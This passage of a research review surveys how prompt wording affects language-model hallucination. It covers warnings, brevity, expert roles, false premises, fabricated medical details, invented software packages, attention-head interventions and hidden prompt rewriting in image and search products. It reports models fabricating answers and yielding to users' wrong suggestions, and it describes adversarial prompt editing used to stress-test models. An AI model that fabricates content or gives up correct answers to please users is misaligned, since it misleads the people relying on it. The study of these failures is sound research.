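With the instruction, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were false fell from more than 90% to 30% at the ordinary reasoning setting. The model can't have lost many right answers in exchange, because fewer than 10% of its answers were right without the instruction and about 3% were right with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of false answers fell from above 70% to 48% at a similar length of reasoning.

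The same instruction made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstain on more than 80% of questions, so Zhao and colleagues left it out for those two models. The abstentions probably replaced right answers as well as false ones. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 25.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly when reasoning. If the abstention rate of more than 80% applied there too, it answered fewer than 20% of the questions with the instruction, so it lost at least six right answers per 100 questions.

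A single warning can therefore reduce correct answers much more in one model than in another. Qwen3-8B could answer few of the questions correctly, so it lost little by abstaining. Claude Sonnet 4 could answer about a quarter of them correctly, and the instruction made it abstain on some of those.

A warning's effect also seems to depend on whether it gives the model an acceptable alternative to guessing, such as permission to say "I don't know". An instruction like "be completely accurate" gives no such alternative. Neither did the truthfulness prompts in *HACK*, and the models still gave wrong answers about facts they knew. But *HACK* tested older and smaller models with a different kind of prompt, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the permission. A fair test would give the same model both kinds of warning and count correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses.

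Warnings may also fail where they are most needed, on confident errors, because a model that assigns a high probability to a false answer is unlikely to treat it as a guess. Simhi and colleagues tested two prompting methods meant to reduce hallucination, including one that asks the model to reflect on its answer. On confident errors about known facts, these methods did worse than the alternatives, which included classifiers that use the model's internal state.

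### Demands for short answers

Developers often ask for short answers to save money or fit a small screen. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this request on 17 leading models from several companies. They varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. Some versions asked for brevity, and others were neutral, such as one that described the task as answering users' questions. They used several wordings of each to reduce the risk that one odd phrase would decide the result.

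Eleven of the 17 models performed significantly worse with the brief versions, by up to 20%. Three model judges marked each answer by majority vote.

Many of the questions came from satirical websites and misleading forum posts, as well as from Wikipedia and newspapers. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the far-right Rassemblement National won an election. The story was satire, so a good answer had to reject the premise, which takes more words than naming a country. One model named Italy and invented a secret agreement.

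Le Jeune and colleagues offer the same explanation, that a short answer leaves too little room to correct a false premise. This fits questions with a false premise well, but it gives less reason to expect harm on a sound question whose full answer is one name or date. The reported comparison doesn't separate the two kinds of question.

An instruction to be brief may also remove useful reasoning. A model without built-in reasoning can reason only in the text of its answer, so asking for a few words has the opposite effect to asking it to "think step by step". Models that reason before writing the visible answer might be less affected, but the comparison of neutral and brief prompts didn't test this.

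Short answers also have an advantage. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which longer responses tended to be less factually precise. A long answer can name the right date and then add three false details. Asking for brevity could therefore reduce the number of false statements per response while making the main answer more likely to be wrong. Studies that mark only the main answer would miss the reduction in false statements.

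### Expert roles and irrelevant details

Another popular instruction assigns the model a role, such as "You are an expert in biology". *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested roles of different lengths on six models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest role and 66.3% with a long one.

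Expert roles had mixed effects on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a model judge scores out of ten. They raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and 0.20 for the humanities. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. Better presentation also raises scores, and Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to better structure, not added knowledge.

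One of their examples concerns the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Only one of the 36 combinations gives less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. Mistral-7B got this right without a role, but when assigned the role of a mathematics expert, it counted nine combinations below 3.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes the model prioritize following instructions over recalling facts. Consistent with this, longer roles lowered MMLU scores more, and roles did more harm to models with more training in following system prompts. But longer roles also add more irrelevant text, which could also lower scores. Comparing a role with neutral text of the same length would help to separate the two explanations.

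*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found less harm from expert roles. The study tested nine open models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Performance improved or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role.

Some models still did worse when given an expert role. Gemma-2-27B lost accuracy on 22% of tasks when it was told to act as a narrow specialist, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation, and gained accuracy on half as many. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks with a somewhat broader expert role and did not get significantly worse on any.

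The length of the roles may explain part of the disagreement. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-line roles, while Hu and colleagues also used detailed descriptions, which lowered scores the most. Length can't explain all of it, because even the shortest role in the MMLU trial lowered the score by 3.6 points. The two studies also used different models and tests.

Irrelevant details were more consistently harmful. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names, such as Gustavo or Fatima, or a favourite colour, accuracy on some tasks fell by almost 30 percentage points.

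For each task, they reported the result for whichever irrelevant detail scored worst. This exaggerates the typical harm, because the worst of several names will usually score below average even if names make no difference. But chance can't plausibly explain a fall of almost 30 points, because even the smallest task had 200 questions. A change of format might explain part of the fall. Their software looked for answers that matched set text patterns, so a model that introduced itself as Gustavo and laid out its answer differently could lose marks without stating anything false.

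For open-ended questions, roles seem to change the style of an answer more than its quality. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four prompting conditions using 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles, and found only small overall differences. Roles worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology, while the plain prompt often did better on requests for an explanation. These evaluations don't count false statements, so they could miss cases where answers sound more professional but contain just as many errors.

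### The asker's tone

Some prompts in *HACK* imitated users who were anxious, pleading or flattering. The models made about as many errors with these prompts as with unemotional instructions to be truthful, and often slightly more, so there is little evidence that emotion itself caused the errors.

Confidence had a clearer effect when the user's message contained a doubtful claim. Le Jeune and colleagues presented the same false or controversial claims in different tones, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". Tone significantly affected ten of the 17 models, and the more confident messages made them up to 15% less accurate at rejecting the claims.

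## Prompts that contain or request something false

Researchers have also deliberately put falsehoods into prompts to see how models respond. These experiments provide the strongest evidence that a prompt can cause a false answer.

| The prompt contains or requests | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| A false premise | "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" | Correct the premise |
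| A suggested wrong answer | "Is this review positive or negative? I'm pretty sure it's positive." | Judge the review on its own words |
| Detail that the source lacks | "Summarise this article and add any relevant details." | Keep to the article |
| Something that doesn't exist | "Show me how to use this software package", when nobody has published it | Say that it doesn't exist |

When a prompt suggests a false answer, the question still has a correct one, so the model only has to ignore the suggestion. When a prompt requests something that doesn't exist, the model has to say so, and a model that always tries to help will fail.

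### False premises

The London question comes from *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which tested the small open model Minerva-7B on 25 facts. Each fact appeared with a matching falsehood in five framings, and every prompt invited the model to correct mistakes. A leading question misled the model on only one fact. When the question assumed the falsehood and asked about something else, as the London question does, the model left the falsehood uncorrected for about 18 of the 25 facts, judging by the study's paired comparisons.

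Minerva-7B could therefore reject most of these falsehoods when the prompt drew attention to them. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes an earlier study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed those claims more strongly.

Models differ widely in how they handle false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions, such as requests for a property of something that doesn't exist. The model invented answers to 69.1% of them. A Gemma model did so for about 26% of the same questions, and a Llama model for about 13%.

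### Fabricated details in medical cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one fabricated detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Physicians checked the cases before six models responded to them. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail.

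The rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. Turning off the randomness in the models' output made no significant difference. These errors are unusually easy to trace to the prompt, because a model would be unlikely to bring up serum neurostatin if the prompt didn't mention it.

The researchers also tested a one-line caution reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test on GPT-5, again with one mitigating prompt, in *New Model, Old Risks?*.

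| Model | Elaborated on the fabrication | With the cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the caution and much better with it. A fixed instruction can therefore prevent many hallucinations of this kind. The truthfulness instructions in *HACK* accompanied questions that contained nothing false, whereas this caution pointed the model to the source of the error.

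Every case contained a fabrication, so these figures can't measure how often the caution would make a model doubt a real but unusual finding. Such doubt could be a serious problem if a developer added the caution to every question. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking presuppositions poorly makes models worse at general question answering.

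False medical claims can mislead a model even without invented terms. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study of more than a million prompts across nine models, which found that the models could repeat false claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions of health.

### Suggested wrong answers

In *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with prompts that favoured the wrong answer. The models had to say whether reviews were positive or negative, using 2,000 film reviews from IMDB and 2,000 reviews from Yelp. One version of the prompt added "I'm pretty sure it's positive" to a negative review, or the reverse. Another listed made-up details as if they came from the review and asked whether one could conclude that the review had the opposite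 of its true sentiment. Both versions included the full review.

The table shows accuracy on the Yelp reviews, with three made-up details per prompt.

| Model | Question alone | Wrong answer suggested | Made-up details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97.3% | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 93.9% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.9% | 93.0% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 98.2% | 98.4% | 92.5% |

The models rarely misjudged a review when given the question alone, so the added words caused nearly all the extra errors. Newer and larger models were less affected. A bare suggestion had no effect on Llama-3-70B's Yelp score, but made-up details still lowered it by almost six points.

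The prompts with made-up details also named the wrong sentiment, so the last two columns don't separate the effect of the details from that of the suggestion. In a further test that separates them better, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 75.2% with one made-up detail, 66.3% with two and 57.1% with three. But on the film reviews, where the prompts had only one made-up detail, the same model was less accurate with the suggestion alone (36.0%) than with the detail added (44.2%).

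Choosing between "positive" and "negative" is also a narrow test, and a wrong label is weak evidence of a false statement. Shangguan and colleagues also tested factual questions, putting a common misconception before each question in TruthfulQA. For example, they put a saying that watermelon seeds grow into watermelons in the stomach before a question about what happens to people who eat the seeds. With the misconceptions added, Mistral-7B gave the best answer the highest score on 40.1% of questions, down from 52.1%.

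Two popular instructions did not help Llama-2-7B with the made-up details. Its accuracy on the Yelp reviews was 57.1% with neither instruction, 55.2% when it was told to reason step by step, and 48.3% when it was told to think twice.

Rewriting the prompt helped much more, raising Llama-2-7B's accuracy to 75.6% when the model first turned the misleading prompt into a neutral one and answered only that. Accuracy was still below the original 97.3%, perhaps because some rewrites kept part of the misleading text. Rewriting can therefore remove a falsehood from a misleading question, although it can also add one to a sound question.

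Shangguan and colleagues' own method goes a step further by comparing the model's scores for each possible next token under the two prompts:

combined score = (1 + α) × score with neutral prompt − α × score with misleading prompt

With α = 1, a token becomes less likely if the misleading prompt favours it more than the neutral prompt does. This adjustment raised accuracy only slightly further, to 76.7%, so most of the gain came from the rewrite.

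More capable models can also accept a user's wrong suggestion. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes a test called EchoBench, in which a confident user proposes a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. The most effective prompts presented the user as a senior physician. Both models are well behind current models, so these rates may no longer be typical.

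### Requests for detail that the source lacks

A prompt can invite a false answer without stating anything false. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model edit prompts until another model hallucinated. They started with 500 prompts on subjects such as cooking, law and sport, each with source material. After each edit, a judge model scored the answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 100, and the editing model used the score and the judge's explanation to try again.

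In the main setting, the average score rose from 25 to 82 when the edits were meant to cause statements that the source didn't support, and from 29 to 79 when they were meant to cause errors of reasoning or interpretation. These increases overstate the effect of a typical edit because Lee and colleagues kept the highest-scoring answer from up to five rounds, so a score that was high by chance would count even if the edits did nothing.

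The editor most often cut source content and removed safeguards, such as an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. For example, it replaced a question about a particular angle cut with a request for a general guide to cutting roof angles. Under half a percent of all edits directly requested unsupported detail, although one of the shortened prompts also told the model to add any details it thought important.

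These counts show how often the editor made each kind of edit, not how much each kind increased hallucination. The editor mostly made the same two changes on 100 new examples where it received no feedback, so it hadn't simply learned that they worked best. Judge scores rose for only 78 of those 200 rewrites, although the rewrites were meant to cause hallucinations. Testing each kind of edit alone, on the same starting prompts, would show which ones increase hallucination.

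Some edited prompts were also unfair tests. An expert examined 50 of them and judged that 43 were still answerable from the source, of which 35 asked for nothing beyond it. Of the edited prompts, 219 passed stricter automated checks, and 89 of the answers to these contained unsupported claims. This is strong evidence that models can go beyond a source even when the question is fair, but weaker evidence that the edits caused the failures, because the researchers didn't report the same count for the original prompts.

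Edits that worked on one model often failed on another. Lee and colleagues gave 200 edited prompts to five models, and each model scored at least 80 on 107 to 114 of them. Only 20 prompts reached that score on all five models, and about 11 would have done so by chance if the models' failures were unrelated. A developer who tests an edited prompt on one model may therefore miss its failures on another.

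### Requests for things that do not exist

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy as asked. Some named a package (a bundle of ready-made code) that nobody had published. Others asked for something mathematically impossible or set contradictory requirements. They also wrote 91 solvable requests by making small changes to the impossible ones, such as replacing an invented package with a real one.

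They gave all the requests to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The models fabricated something in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. The rest were sound answers, such as ones that silently corrected a misspelled name. On the solvable requests, the models fabricated in 5% of responses and wrongly refused only once in 1,547. Changing a few words in a request can therefore make models much more likely to fabricate.

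One request, which mentioned a tight deadline, was for help loading settings from a file with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. Made-up packages are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish harmful code under the made-up name and wait for people to install it.

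The models did worst when the request looked normal.

| What the request contained | Responses with fabrication |
|---|---|
| An invented JavaScript package | 94% |
| An invented Rust package | 87% |
| An invented Python package | 63% |
| A misspelled name of a real package | 14% |
| A classic problem with an unusual condition | 5% |

When prompts asked for something theoretically impossible, the fabrication rate fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest. When prompts mentioned invented packages or features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can reason that two requirements contradict each other, but it can't tell from a plausible name whether a package exists.

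Two-thirds of the fabrications came without a warning. In another 19%, the model generated a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then generated the code anyway.

Dasu and colleagues also found that the request explained 34% of the variance in outcomes (how much they differ from their average), while the model that answered it explained 15%. With 17 responses per request, the first figure would be about 6% by chance even if all requests were equally hard. Correcting for that leaves about 30%.

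The 270 requests were for different tasks, from nearly harmless typos to invented packages that fooled almost every model, so this result doesn't measure the effect of wording. A set of more similar tasks would have produced a lower figure. The result is good evidence that what a prompt asks for matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the answer changes when a rewriter rephrases the same request.

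The comparison of framings is more relevant to that question. Each request used one of ten templates. Models fabricated in response to 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, compared with 44% of "quick question" requests and 43% of requests from someone learning the language. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models comply more readily when a task sounds like approved, routine work. If so, a rewriter that turns a hesitant question into a direct work request could increase fabrication.

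The evidence for this is weak. Each request appeared in only one framing, so the framings were tested on different tasks, with 21 to 32 requests per framing. Given the published margins of error, the highest and lowest of ten equally good framings would typically differ by about 17 points by chance, and the observed gap was 21. The order stayed the same after an adjustment for the type of request, which strengthens the evidence slightly. Testing every request in all ten framings would settle the question.

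### How a prompt can override a picture

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined what happens inside the model, which experiments that only compare prompts with answers can't show. It studied three models that accept both images and text, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first asked how many objects were in a picture, for example three waterlilies, and kept the pictures that the model counted correctly. They then overstated the number by up to five, for example by asking the model to describe "the four waterlilies" in the image.

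When a picture had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but followed the false number in the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, they followed the false number up to 80% or 90% of the time, even describing fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

The models had counted all these pictures correctly, but they were less certain about the larger numbers. When asked for the count directly, they gave the right number a lower probability and nearby numbers a higher one. Two of the models were moderately more likely to follow the prompt when they were less certain, while in the third the link was weak. This fits the earlier point that small changes to a prompt matter most when a model is guessing.

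The next step was to find the parts of the model responsible. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains several *attention heads*. A head moves information between tokens. For the token that the model is working on, it gives every available token a weight and adds up information from them in proportion:

output of the head = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the information from the first token, a₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a head gives a large weight to the word "four" in the prompt, it carries information from that word to the place where the model is writing its answer. In these models, pieces of the image also act as tokens, so a larger weight on "four" leaves less weight for the picture of three flowers.

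The researchers disabled one head at a time by replacing its output with an average, which kept the signal at a normal size but removed any information about the particular prompt. They ranked the heads by how often disabling them switched the answer from the false number to the true one, then disabled the top three heads together in one model and the top ten in the other two. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads from the same layers.

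The table shows how often each model repeated the false number.

| Model | All heads working | Random heads disabled | Selected heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% |

The models also gave the true number in 71% to 78% of cases, up from 31% to 46%. Accuracy on the plain counting question fell by less than a point in one model and rose in the other two, so the intervention hadn't simply damaged the models.

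This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the heads while keeping the picture and the prompt the same. If they had only observed that certain heads were active during errors, the activity might have been a side effect. The comparison with random heads rules out the possibility that disabling any few heads would have the same effect.

Some improvement on this task is unsurprising because the heads were chosen for their success at it, but the same heads also mattered in another task. When the prompt named the wrong colour for an object, disabling these heads cut the share of answers that followed the prompt from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

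Some evidence suggests that text alone would produce similar behaviour. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL process images differently but use the same underlying language model, and five of their ten most important heads were the same. The copying therefore seems to come largely from the language model.

This remedy may not work for rewritten questions, though. In the counting task, the correct answer was in the picture, so the model could still find it once the false number lost its influence. A model answering a rewritten question has only the rewrite and what it learned in training. If it never learned the relevant fact, it will still have to guess after the false detail is suppressed. The experiment also covered only three fairly small models and didn't test rewritten questions.

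### When a rewriter adds the falsehood

In most of these trials, a researcher put the false or impossible element into the prompt, but a rewriter can add one by accident. Suppose a user asks an answerable question, such as how to load settings from a file in JavaScript. If the rewriter makes the question more specific by adding the package name "dotenv-vault-lite", the answering model receives almost the same request that fooled 16 of 17 models.

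Other well-meant additions can have similar effects. A rewrite can create a false premise by adding the wrong year, suggest the wrong answer by resolving an ambiguity, or request detail that the documents don't contain by asking for a fuller account.

How many errors this adds depends on two rates:

added errors = share of rewrites that add a harmful falsehood × share of those that the answering model follows

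If 4% of rewrites added a falsehood and the model followed half of them, rewriting would produce two extra false answers per 100 questions. Trials with planted falsehoods measure only how often the model follows them, and researchers chose those falsehoods to be misleading. Singh and colleagues found that rewriters do invent details such as patients' ages, but an age that is a few years off will often leave the answer unchanged.

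The second rate could still be high for a rewriter's mistakes. A language model writes fluently, so the false details it adds are more likely to resemble a plausible package name than an obvious typo. These details also tend to enter the question as background, like "capital of France" in the question about London's population, where Minerva-7B usually did not correct the falsehood.

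## What observation of questions and products adds

In the experiments covered so far, researchers decided how to change each prompt. Other evidence comes from questions in their original wording and from commercial products that rewrite prompts without telling the user.

### Which questions get wrong answers

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for features of questions that are associated with hallucination. They belong to the group behind QueryBandits and used the same 13 benchmarks and version of GPT-4o, with 369,837 questions. Most of these questions were written for tests and quizzes, so they may differ from what customers type into a chatbot, although the researchers call them "real-world queries".

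GPT-4o labelled each question for 17 yes/no features, as in QueryBandits. "Tell me about Tesla" lacks specificity because it could refer to the company, its cars or its shares. "Which vaccines are not mRNA-based?" contains a negation. "Is he the same person who founded the company?" has an unclear reference because nothing identifies "he". A question counts as answerable if the supplied text or common knowledge is enough to answer it, so "Who wrote The Road?" qualifies but "Will Stock X crash next month?" doesn't.

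To measure risk, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each question six times and answer each version. A question was safe if none of the six answers was a hallucination, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were. They scored the answers with the QueryBandits formula and set the cut-off between good and bad at 0.5. The model judge's verdict accounts for 0.6 of a possible 1, so it alone decides whether an answer passes, and "hallucination" here means an answer that the judge marked wrong.

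The share of risky questions varied widely with the format of the task. It was 8% when GPT-4o had a passage containing the answer, 23% for multiple-choice questions, and 45% when it answered in its own words without a passage.

Watson and colleagues then used *ordinal regression*, a statistical method for outcomes that fall into ordered categories. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features a question has. The higher the total, the likelier the question is to be risky:

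log-odds of being risky = total − cut-off

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each weight can be converted to an *odds ratio*, the number by which a feature multiplies the odds. The last column shows the result of applying each ratio to a question that would otherwise have a 50% chance of being risky.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
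| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 70% |
| Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | 64% |
| Negation | 1.36 | 58% |
| Unclear reference | 1.24 | 55% |
| Clear intention | 0.85 | 46% |
| Answerable | 0.33 | 25% |

The main results kept the same direction when the researchers left out each dataset in turn. The result for negation is less certain than its odds ratio makes it look. Negation's simple correlation with risk is only 0.028, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the paper's introduction lists complex negation among the features with minimal association.

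The strong result for answerability may have little to do with wording. GPT-4o both labeled the questions as answerable or unanswerable and answered them. If it tends to label a question unanswerable when it lacks the information to answer it, the label will predict its errors however clear the wording is.

### Why removing a feature may not remove the errors

Suppose someone asks "What did the treaty say about the border?" and means an obscure treaty between two medieval principalities. The question is vague because it doesn't name the treaty, and hard because little about the treaty survives. If a model invents a clause, the error counts towards vagueness in the regression. A rewrite could add the treaty's name and date, but it would not give the model the treaty's terms.

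Vagueness and difficulty may often occur together, because people who know little about a subject can find it hard to ask a precise question. Some benchmark questions are also both vague and difficult. Paid online workers wrote SQuAD's questions while reading passages that contained the answers, but one version of the test leaves the passages out. Without its passage, a clear question can become vague, and it is harder to answer.

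Watson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing questions that were alike in their other features and came from similar datasets. Vague questions were still 20 to 21 percentage points more likely to be risky than specific ones. The gap was 8 to 10 points for complex clauses and 6 to 7 for unclear references. They had too few comparable questions to estimate it for negation or answerability. None of the 17 features records how obscure the subject is, so part of the gap for vagueness could still be due to more obscure subjects.

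Across all the questions, longer inputs were associated with lower hallucination risk, but among questions that GPT-4o answered without a passage, risk rose with length. The likely reason is that the length measure included any passage supplied with the question, so the longest inputs often contained the answer. A developer who relied on the overall figure might lengthen every question and make the answers worse.

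The study's risk measure also makes the effect of wording hard to isolate. The features describe the original question, but the risk label comes from answers to six rewordings. If GPT-4o simplified a complicated question while rewording it and then answered wrongly, the study still counted the error against the complicated original. The six versions share a subject but differ in wording, so the label probably reflects the subject more than the wording.

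Watson and colleagues warn against reading their results as causal, but they suggest adding limits (such as a time, place or name), stating the intention, and clarifying ambiguous words in advance. Their data give little support for adding limits in general, because questions that already contained them were no less likely to be risky than comparable questions without them. The advice also suits users, who know which year they mean, better than rewriting models, which may have to infer it. In the QueryBandits experiment, the "expand" instruction, which adds such details, did the most harm.

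### HalluciBot

*Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?* (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, presented HalluciBot, a small model that estimates from a question alone whether GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, would answer some version of it wrongly. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

To produce training data, the researchers had GPT-3.5 reword each of the 369,837 questions in five "radically different" ways, then answer the original and all five rewordings. They labelled a question hallucinatory if at least one of the six answers didn't match the reference.

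HalluciBot classified 69.5% of the test questions correctly, a modest improvement on the 59.3% expected from always predicting an error. Its F1 score, which balances catching risky questions against raising false alarms, was 76.0%, compared with about 74.4% for always predicting an error. HalluciBot caught 83% of the questions that led to an error, but it also flagged about half of those that GPT-3.5 answered correctly all six times.

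The data behind HalluciBot are more informative about rewriting than its predictions are. In a separate run, GPT-3.5 answered each question six times in its original wording, which shows how much its answers vary by chance.

| | Original asked six times | Original and five rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 67.9% | 63.9% |
| All six answers right | 56.4% | 44.3% |
| At least one answer right | 78.3% | 79.4% |

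Rewording made GPT-3.5 much less likely to answer correctly every time, but hardly more likely to answer correctly at least once. In the run with rewordings, it scored 68.6% on the original questions and averaged 63.9% across all six versions. This implies a score of about 63.0% on the rewordings, a loss of between five and six points. The loss was about the same size with a passage, with multiple-choice options and with neither.

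Chance can't explain this loss across so many questions. The comparison also did not use the filter from the QueryBandits experiment, which kept only questions that GPT-4o was known to answer inconsistently. But the instruction asked for very different wording rather than clearer questions, and some rewordings may have changed the meaning. GPT-3.5 may also have memorised some of the original questions. The result is good evidence that careless rewording adds wrong answers, at least with an older model, but weaker evidence that a rewrite designed to help would do the same.

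Watson and colleagues also tested HalluciBot as a guide for rewriting. When GPT-3.5 rewrote every test question without guidance, HalluciBot's prediction improved for 6.5% of them and worsened for 3.2%. These percentages count changes in HalluciBot's predictions, not answers that became correct or incorrect.

The abstract reports 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions with guided rewriting. In that figure, a question counts as correct if any of five answers is right. Five random guesses among four options would include the right one about 76% of the time. Unguided rewriting of the questions that HalluciBot flagged reached 92.9% by the same measure, so the guidance added less than three points.

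### Hidden rewriting in image generators

In many image generators, a language model expands the user's request before the image model receives it. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, examined the expanded prompts in DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator. The language model expanded "generate a banana" into a description of a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana on a white background. Small differences in the request could change what it added. It sometimes asked for a diverse group when the request was "a group of rich people", but didn't mention diversity when the request was "rich people".

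In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) used a randomised experiment to measure the effect of this rewriting. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. One group used DALL-E 2, an older model, another used DALL-E 3 with its normal hidden rewriting by GPT-4, and a third used DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. Software scored how closely each image resembled the target.

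When GPT-4 was told to leave prompts alone, the average score was 0.0164 higher with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2. With normal rewriting, it was only 0.0069 higher, so rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage (margin of error 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewrites and found that GPT-4 had often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning.

The 58% loss amounts to only about a tenth of a standard deviation in the scores, because the advantage itself was small. However, GPT-4 still rewrote some prompts despite the instruction not to, so the experiment may understate the full effect.

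Copying a picture is also an unusually strict test. If the target shows a peeled banana on a kitchen table, a rewrite that asks for an unpeeled one on a white background makes the result worse. Someone who only wants a picture of a banana might be happy with either. The experiment measured fidelity to the request rather than factual hallucination, since an unwanted white background isn't a false claim about the world.

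Google's Gemini produced a better-known failure in February 2024. When asked for a portrait of an American Founding Father, it showed a Native American man, a Black man and an Asian man, among others, according to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Hidden rewriting is a plausible cause. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, but he didn't say whether this tuning involved changing prompts. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* states as fact that Gemini rewrote prompts. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, told The Washington Post that Google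 might have added ethnic terms to prompts, or might have generated extra images and favoured those showing darker skin.

These images misrepresent history, so they are closer to factual errors than an unwanted background is. But they became known through posts people chose to share, so they don't show how often the problem occurred. When a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for an engineer, a teacher and several other kinds of people, it showed white people each time.

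Hidden changes to image prompts have continued since then. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, a language model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises image prompts to improve the results, and developers can read the revised prompts. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, customers who use DALL-E 3 through the company's Azure cloud service can't turn the rewriting off.

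### Hidden rewriting in search and research assistants

Assistants that answer factual questions also rewrite them. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that when ChatGPT uses an outside search provider, it typically turns the user's question into one or more search queries. In its example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, and ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". ChatGPT may then send narrower queries based on the first results.

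ChatGPT can also add saved information about the user to a search query. If a user has previously mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan restaurants there. ChatGPT can add these details without inventing them because the user supplied them earlier. They could still make the search results worse if they are out of date, or if the user is choosing a restaurant for someone else.

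Google describes a method called "query fan-out" for the AI answers in its search engine, in which the model runs several searches for one question. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. A single rewrite about herbicides would fail a user who wants to avoid chemicals. Several searches reduce that risk, though the answering model must then choose among more results.

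ChatGPT's deep research feature, which writes long reports from web sources, is closer to the fixed rewrites in the QueryBandits experiment. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, one model asks the user clarifying questions, and another step turns the replies and the original request into a more detailed prompt for the research model. An error in the rewrite could therefore affect the whole report as well as individual searches. But the user's replies can also give the rewriting step more information about what the user wants.

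Almost no public data shows whether these features increase or reduce false answers in real use. OpenAI's and Google's documentation describes how the rewriting works but doesn't give error rates with and without it. The DALL-E 3 experiment compares results with and without rewriting, but for images and an assigned task. A company could measure the effect on false answers by answering a random sample of real questions both ways and having people check the answers without knowing which came from a rewrite.

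## Why prompting strategies are hard to compare

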